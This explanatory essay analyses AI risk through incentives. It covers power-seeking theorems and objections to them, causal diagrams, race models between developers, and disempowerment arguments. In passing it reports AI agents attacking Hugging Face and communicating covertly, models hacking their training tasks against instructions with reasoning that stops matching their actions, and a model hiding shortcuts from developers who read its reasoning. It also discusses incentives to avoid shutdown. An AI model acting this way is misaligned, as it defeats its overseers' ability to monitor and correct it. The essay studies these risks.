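Everitt and colleagues' tests start from a known goal, but nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has reason to avoid shutdown because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." If the claim is true, people can predict something about advanced AI without knowing its goal.

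In a causal diagram, the argument is a path from the agent's decision through "still running" to its utility, whatever that utility is. The path shows only that an incentive to keep running is possible. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove how common this incentive is.

They used Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An agent with an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with a discount rate γ that makes later rewards count for less. They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

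Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The average is over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down must stay in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the better one, which gives it a power of 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

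Turner and colleagues proved that one state has more power than another under most reward functions if it offers a copy of all the other state's options, plus more. Under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal. In these theorems, "most" means that, of all the ways to rearrange any given reward function's rewards among the states, the result holds for at least as many as it fails for.

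An agent that tries to maximize its long-run average reward might be able to end up permanently in one of three states: off, A or B. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In two of the six possible orders, "off" has the highest reward, so the agent lets people shut it down. In the other four, it avoids shutdown. With a thousand possible end states, shutdown would be the best choice in only one order in a thousand. This is why staying alive in the video game Pac-Man is the best strategy under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

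Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite models, while real systems are rarely optimal and often can't observe everything relevant. They conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also noted that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the rearrangements aren't equally likely in practice.

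### What the theorems leave unproved

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results fall well short of what people need for a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
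- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system might likewise find power useful and still not think seeking it is worth the harm. In a causal diagram, other paths to the utility may outweigh the path through power, and the diagram doesn't show which is stronger.

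One of his three objections to the theorems is that they concern the wrong claim. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make a system harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the system would try. Seeking power as Turner and colleagues define it doesn't show this either, because an agent could seek such power to benefit humanity or save the whales.

In another objection, designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a set of a thousand harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. The example with A and B then has 1,002 end states, and the best one is in Dreamland in 1,000 out of every 1,002 rearrangements. The reasoning that predicted shutdown avoidance now implies that almost every agent would go to Dreamland. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the Dreamland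 states are all much alike, making the prediction wrong, then counting states was never a good way to predict behavior.

The last objection is that an agent pursues its own goals, not rearrangements of them. An agent whose rewards are 3 for "off", 2 for A and 1 for B will choose "off", and the four rearrangements that favor A or B don't affect its choice. They would matter if training could easily have produced any of them, but that would need separate evidence about training, because counting rearrangements doesn't by itself show how probable each one is.

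Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose formal work found that superintelligent agents may tend to favor keeping their options open. Gallow points out that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that prefers not to give up options doesn't necessarily try to make them as secure as possible. It might decline to switch itself off but not try to disarm everyone who could switch it off.

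These objections are convincing against anyone who treats the theorems as a proof that AI will seek to take over. They weaken goal realization less, since it rests mostly on the point that an agent needs to be running to get things done. They also don't show that catastrophic goal pursuit is unlikely, a claim for which Thorstad relies partly on how well language models understand morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right reasons. That is good evidence that the model understands the moral point, but Google's run shows that training can make what a model does differ from what it writes. Some evidence also suggests that training for reward can encourage the pursuit of power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment in which language models trained to maximize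 their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines three versions of the idea, of different strengths, and defends what he calls a "kernel of truth" in it. He argues that it is more likely to predict behavior if agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad's bank robber illustrates why this might be so. Stealing a little money puts the robber's reputation and freedom at risk, but someone with near-absolute power would have much less to fear from others. Only the agent's own values would then hold it back, and the theorems don't cover how training shapes those values.

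The attack on Hugging Face was goal pursuit in Thorstad's terms, because the agents sought access useful for their task. It is not evidence of catastrophic goal pursuit, because taking over was not one of their goals.

### When the diagram doesn't match the system

A path missing from the diagram rules out an incentive only if the path is also missing in the real world. Everitt and colleagues say that people must know the causal relationships, which is easier when those relationships follow from the designers' own choices. They add that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. OpenAI's designers, for example, would have drawn no arrows between the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but those agents found a way to communicate. More capable systems will be better at finding routes their designers overlooked, so the guarantee is least reliable for the systems that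 worry people most.

Designers can also add an arrow by accident. In a preliminary investigation, a team at the UK AI Security Institute trained models on coding tasks with known vulnerabilities. The models learned to exploit them during training, although the team had explicitly asked them not to. In one run, the team used a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a model's text moves away from what the original model would have written. That model's reasoning stopped matching its actions. For example, it might exploit a flaw without having discussed it. In a run without the penalty, the reasoning stayed faithful. The penalty wasn't meant to discourage talk of hacking, but it depends on everything the model writes, so it creates a path from the reasoning to the reward. Sentences about cheating may be unlike the original model's text and therefore lower the reward. The comparison includes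 only two runs, so the difference could also have another cause.

The tests assume an optimal agent, but a real system may be too weak to act on an incentive it has. A recommender that can't predict how posts change opinions won't learn to manipulate opinions deliberately, though it may happen to choose posts that have that effect. A developer who sees no manipulation in a weak model therefore can't conclude that a stronger model with the same reward won't manipulate opinions either.

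A trained system may also pursue something other than its reward. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A diagram with "chests opened" as the utility would have given the wrong prediction, because the agent acted as if collecting keys were a goal in itself. Thorstad thinks such errors become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations. That is plausible for simple mistakes like this one, but wider training doesn't help if the reward favors the wrong behavior, as it did in Google's run.

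Behavior may not reveal which goal a system has learned. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the AI safety group Apollo Research, summarizes his view that current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval rather than secretly working toward a lasting goal. But he warns that a model with a long-term goal could behave identically on a test. The two models would have different utility nodes, "approval on this test" for one and some distant outcome for the other, and passing the test would serve both goals. Their diagrams predict different behavior only when nobody is grading or when the long-term goal is worth more than a good grade.

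### Several agents

Everitt and colleagues' tests cover a single decision by a single agent. That is enough to analyze a recommender or the choice of one overall policy, but developers also react to what their models do. An analyst can include these reactions by assuming that each later decision follows a fixed rule, which turns it into an ordinary chance node. In the Google example, the rule could be that the developer always penalizes a shortcut it reads about. If the developer changes its rule once the model starts hiding shortcuts, the analysis no longer holds.

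In 2003, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to games by giving each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Each agent's utility then depends on what the others do, so analysts look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Such diagrams can represent competing companies and states as well as AI systems. A game can have several equilibria, which makes behavior harder to predict from the diagram than it would be with one agent.

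A developer that reads a model's reasoning can either penalize the shortcuts it finds there or penalize nothing and repair the tests. If it penalizes them, the model gains by hiding its shortcuts, and the developer learns little. If it only repairs the tests, a model that optimizes only for its current task has no reason to hide anything, because the repairs come after it has its score, so openness can be part of an equilibrium. A model that also optimizes for later scores has a reason to hide shortcuts, since every repair removes one it could have used again.

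Reading a model's reasoning without penalizing it could therefore work for one model and fail for another, depending on how far ahead each model's goals extend. According to Schoen's interview, AI companies are moving toward what Anthropic calls "ultra-long horizon" training. If this produces models that care about later tasks, developers may learn less from reading a model's reasoning, even if they never penalize what it writes.

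## What the incentives of companies and states predict

It is usually easier to find out what companies and states want than what an AI system wants. Companies publish accounts and tell investors how they expect to make money, and a government's voters and foreign rivals are no secret. People who can't agree on the probability of an AI future may therefore still agree on who would gain from bringing it about. The method has five steps:

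1. List the outcomes worth considering.
2. For each outcome, name the actors whose choices would lead to it.
3. State what each actor would gain or lose by those choices.
4. Set aside outcomes that need actors to keep acting against their interests.
5. Ask what could change those interests, and go through the list again.

In one possible outcome, every leading AI company stops training larger models for five years, with no law or agreement requiring it. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to the others. A five-year pause would require every company to risk that loss year after year, so step 4 removes it from the list of outcomes. A treaty with inspectors would change what each company loses by stopping, and the pause would go back on the list. Step 4 applies only to lasting behavior, because a company or state can easily act against its interests once, by mistake or on principle.

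### A race between two companies

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

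Suppose there are two companies, µ and e are both 1, and neither company knows how capable it or its rival is. Each can choose full safety or cut its safety to 0.8. A company that cuts alone wins 68% of the time, although one in five of its wins ends in disaster. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's:

| | B keeps full safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps full safety | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
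| A cuts safety | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A does better by cutting no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. So both cut and get 0.40, when they could have had 0.50.

If they can choose any level of safety, they will cut further. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1 in n if there are n teams. Cutting therefore pays as long as

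s × e / µ > 1/n

and stops paying at s = µ/(en). In the example, that is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% and each company's payoff falls to 0.25. With five companies, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because a company that expects to win only one race in five loses less by making its own design riskier. If capability matters more (µ = 2), two companies have no reason to cut at all.

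Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in most of these cases. With µ still at 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

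A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a team that sees a rival close behind risks losing if it is very cautious. The effect of adding teams also varies. If µ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak.

None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody has measured µ or e for AI companies. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model assumes that a disaster hurts all firms equally. If an accident mainly hurt the company that caused it, that company would have more reason to be careful.

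### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a state's performance (its capability minus its safety), the chance that state i beats state j is

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, a state gains very little by cutting safety, so both states stay careful.

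Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart. The laggard then has little reason to take risks, and the leader can be safe and still stay ahead. But if they find they are close, both may cut corners on safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that don't know their own capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

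Emery-Xu and colleagues include the missile race of the 1950s among their historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. The researchers find one case for each combination of a small or large gap with secret or public capabilities, and all four fit the model. But they chose the cases after building the model, so this is weak evidence that the model could have predicted them.

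The result about decisiveness implies that if AI developers become surer which methods work, small leads will be worth more and the incentive to cut safety will grow. Similarly, American, Soviet and German physicists published their work on nuclear fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was practical, but the work became secret and hurried once it was clear how to build one.

In both models, the rivals choose their level of safety only once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies instead watch each other over time. Each step forward raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company that stops advancing still earns from what it has already built. If another month of work would raise profits by 2% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, a company should continue. If the risk is 3%, it should stop, but only if its rival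 stops too, because the risk depends on the more advanced company's technology, so stopping alone doesn't remove it.

If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find this out too slowly, they may race until disaster, and they certainly will if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can lead each company to wait for the other to stop first.

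*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much bleaker model, in which the winner gains so much that rivals deploy early no matter how large the shared disaster would be. Whether a company will ever hold back therefore depends heavily on how much it keeps if it comes second.

### Two arguments that people will lose their influence

Race models are about accidents during development. Two arguments from 2025 use incentives to predict what happens even if AI systems work as their owners intend.

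Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI will supply substitutes for more and more of what people contribute.
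3. Companies and states that keep people in those roles will fall behind competitors that don't.
4. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them.
5. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich without workers can lobby against laws that protect workers.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) start from the "resource curse", in which some states that live on oil money do little for their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Drago and Laine expect AI to put governments and companies everywhere in that position. Companies would replace junior staff first and then work upward. Once most revenue came from AI, those in power would gain little by paying for schools and healthcare, and most people would end up poorer and less able to object. Drago and Laine worry mainly that a few people would keep their influence,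 whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that everyone could lose it.

Both arguments depend on AI doing most work better or more cheaply than people, including work that relies on knowledge nobody has written down. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) lists such tacit knowledge among the barriers to automation, and if that barrier holds, institutions will still need people.

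The resource curse also has exceptions. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and still has one. Democracies also spend heavily on retired people, who can vote but produce little. So a government can have reason to look after people it doesn't need as workers, provided they can remove it from office. This suggests that the effect of AI revenue depends heavily on how strong institutions are when it arrives.

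A further objection, from step 4 of the method, is that gradual disempowerment requires billions of people, many of whom can vote, to let their influence decline over many years despite having a very strong interest in stopping it. Defenders can reply that each step would be small and profitable for somebody, that no voter could stop the process alone, and that by the time most people noticed, their votes might count for less. This is plausible, but voters have often forced governments to restrain profitable industries, so defenders need to explain why they would fail this time.

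*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a common assumption in these scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Building advanced AI takes power plants, chip factories and investors who expect customers. A society where most people are losing their income may not be stable enough to sustain all of these.

Both arguments are better read as predictions of what happens if nobody changes the incentives, because neither group treats its predicted outcome as certain. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, and Drago and Laine want to make institutions more democratic.

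### Slower change by the same method

Narayanan and Kapoor also reason from incentives, but mainly those of the organizations that would use AI. A hospital that buys a faulty system harms patients and faces lawsuits. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to adopt new systems slowly.

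Even organizations that want to move fast have to change how they work to benefit from a new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and today's are probably higher, but there is still a gap between having a tool and relying on it.

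Professionals also have an interest in slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues count professional norms and political resistance among the forces that limit AI's effects. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI, which protect lawyers from competition but may also have other effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market incentives to favor human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is the reverse of what the two-company table predicts, because regulators and customers could see the accidents and punish the company responsible. It is much harder for outsiders to see whether a developer has skipped a safety test. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI,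 and armies may accept more risk than hospitals do.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly. One reason to doubt that prediction is that AI companies already use AI to build AI, and they don't need anyone else's permission to use more of it.

### Whose choices an outcome depends on

All of these analyses assume that actors pursue their interests. They reach different conclusions largely because they start from different actors:

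| Analysis | Main actors | What they stand to gain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race models | Rival developers or states | Being first | They cut safety |
| Gradual disempowerment | Companies and states in competition | Cheaper substitutes for people | People lose influence |
| Intelligence curse | Governments and companies with AI revenue | Income that doesn't depend on citizens | They neglect citizens |
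| Normal technology | Organizations that use AI | Avoiding costly mistakes | Effects come slowly |

An analyst can therefore reach almost any of these conclusions by choosing whom to study. The best protection is to ask who would have to act for an outcome to occur. Mass unemployment requires millions of employers to reorganize their work, so the slowest of them limit its pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is directly relevant. An accident inside an AI company can result from that company's actions alone, and the caution of hospitals does nothing to prevent it. Slow adoption and a dangerous race among developers can happen at the same time.

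### Company leaders ask to be slowed

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support the same day. Their support fits the two-company table better than it fits the assumption that companies simply maximize growth and resist limits. In the table, each company would prefer that both keep full safety but would lose if it alone did so.

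Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An observer could have expected from the model and these remarks that companies would call for joint restraint, but not when they would do so.

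Other explanations also appeal to incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto mentions a reading of the essay as marketing for that sale. A leading company might well want to freeze its lead, but then its rivals should have objected, and they didn't. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right", and that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk gave up nothing by agreeing, so his reply is only slight evidence against the explanation that Anthropic wanted to freeze its lead.

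If Amodei had refused to slow down, people could have said that he was protecting his market share. If a profit motive can explain both his request for a slowdown and a refusal, neither is evidence for that motive. What companies do alone and to their own disadvantage is more informative. Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train its next model doesn't fit well with a strict race model, though the company may have lost little enough to make up for it in goodwill or better security.

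### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, which they say makes subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

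In the race models, a company that slows down alone loses, so the remedy is an agreement to slow down together. The plaintiffs in the suit say that such an agreement is illegal, and none of the models includes a court. Someone who had applied step 2 more broadly would have listed customers and their lawyers, who gain if they win damages, and could have expected a suit like this. Amodei predicted the legal obstacle, though not who would sue or when. He wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

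### Moonshot removes hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the files needed to run it) anyone would be able to download. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5%. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

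Moonshot gave up performance for safety while competing with stronger American rivals, which is the opposite of what a simple race model predicts. Several incentives could explain the choice. About a week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware. The published draft probably didn't cause the decision, because developers remove material from training long before a release, but Moonshot may have seen it coming. The company may also have feared blame for an attack carried out with its model. As The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes, users can strip out safeguards that a developer adds later, so training is the best place to act.

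Moonshot may also have given up less by taking the precaution than the scores suggest. It kept the model's general coding skills, which matter to far more customers than hacking does, and the model still beat its predecessor on the hacking test. The race model's assumption that every unit of safety reduces performance by a unit was probably wrong here.

These explanations were all made after the event. An analyst could turn them into a prediction by saying now that open-model companies will remove dangerous abilities that few customers pay for and keep those that are commercially valuable. If Moonshot or a rival gave up a profitable ability for safety reasons, that would count against the prediction.

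### How interests change

Governments can change the payoffs with fines. In the first two-company table, cutting safety gains a company 0.04 if its rival is safe and 0.08 if its rival cuts too. A fine above 0.08, or 8% of the value of a safe win, would make full safety the better choice in either case. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to be above 0.32. Better verification allows smaller fines, which is one argument for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

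Narayanan and Kapoor cite American meatpackers, steamboat operators and clothing factories, which once competed by neglecting safety and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. These examples are encouraging for competition within one country, but no regulator has the same authority over both the United States and China. States can, however, offer each other rewards. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions in the model, both states have reason to keep the pact even if no one enforces it.

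Actors also misjudge their interests. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how competition with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. The crashes that followed killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to study nuclear weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. An analysis based on real interests would have mispredicted both cases, because people act on what they believe their interests are. Analysts of AI therefore need to know what executives and officials believe about the risks and their rivals, and those beliefs can change within months.

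### "The race is inevitable"

Some people use a race model to argue against trying to slow AI down. They say that if one country stops, another will carry on, so stopping achieves nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race, one of which is that somebody else is racing or probably will. When two countries each assume this about the other, their assumptions help to bring about the race.

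The two-company example shows when this matters. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, A's payoffs become:

| | B keeps full safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps full safety | 0.750 | 0.592 |
| A cuts safety | 0.704 | 0.600 |

Full safety is now A's better choice if B is safe, and cutting is slightly better if B cuts. A should therefore keep full safety if it thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that B will. Someone who convinces both companies that the other will never hold back can cause a race that neither had reason to start. (If the companies could adjust their safety in small steps, they would work their way back to full safety.)

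The argument that the race is inevitable is stronger when there are many rivals. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, there is a 77% chance that five companies all keep it, but only a 36% chance that twenty do. The argument is also stronger when enmity is high, as in the first table, where cutting is the better choice whatever the rival does. So someone who calls the race inevitable is making a claim about enmity and about what laws and inspectors can achieve, and should defend it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

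Hassabis's answer in January is some evidence that at least one leading company would rather stop if its rivals did. But a company that planned to cheat would have given the same answer. Outside evaluators could find out whether the company would actually stop, while assuming in advance that the race can't be stopped leaves that question unanswered.
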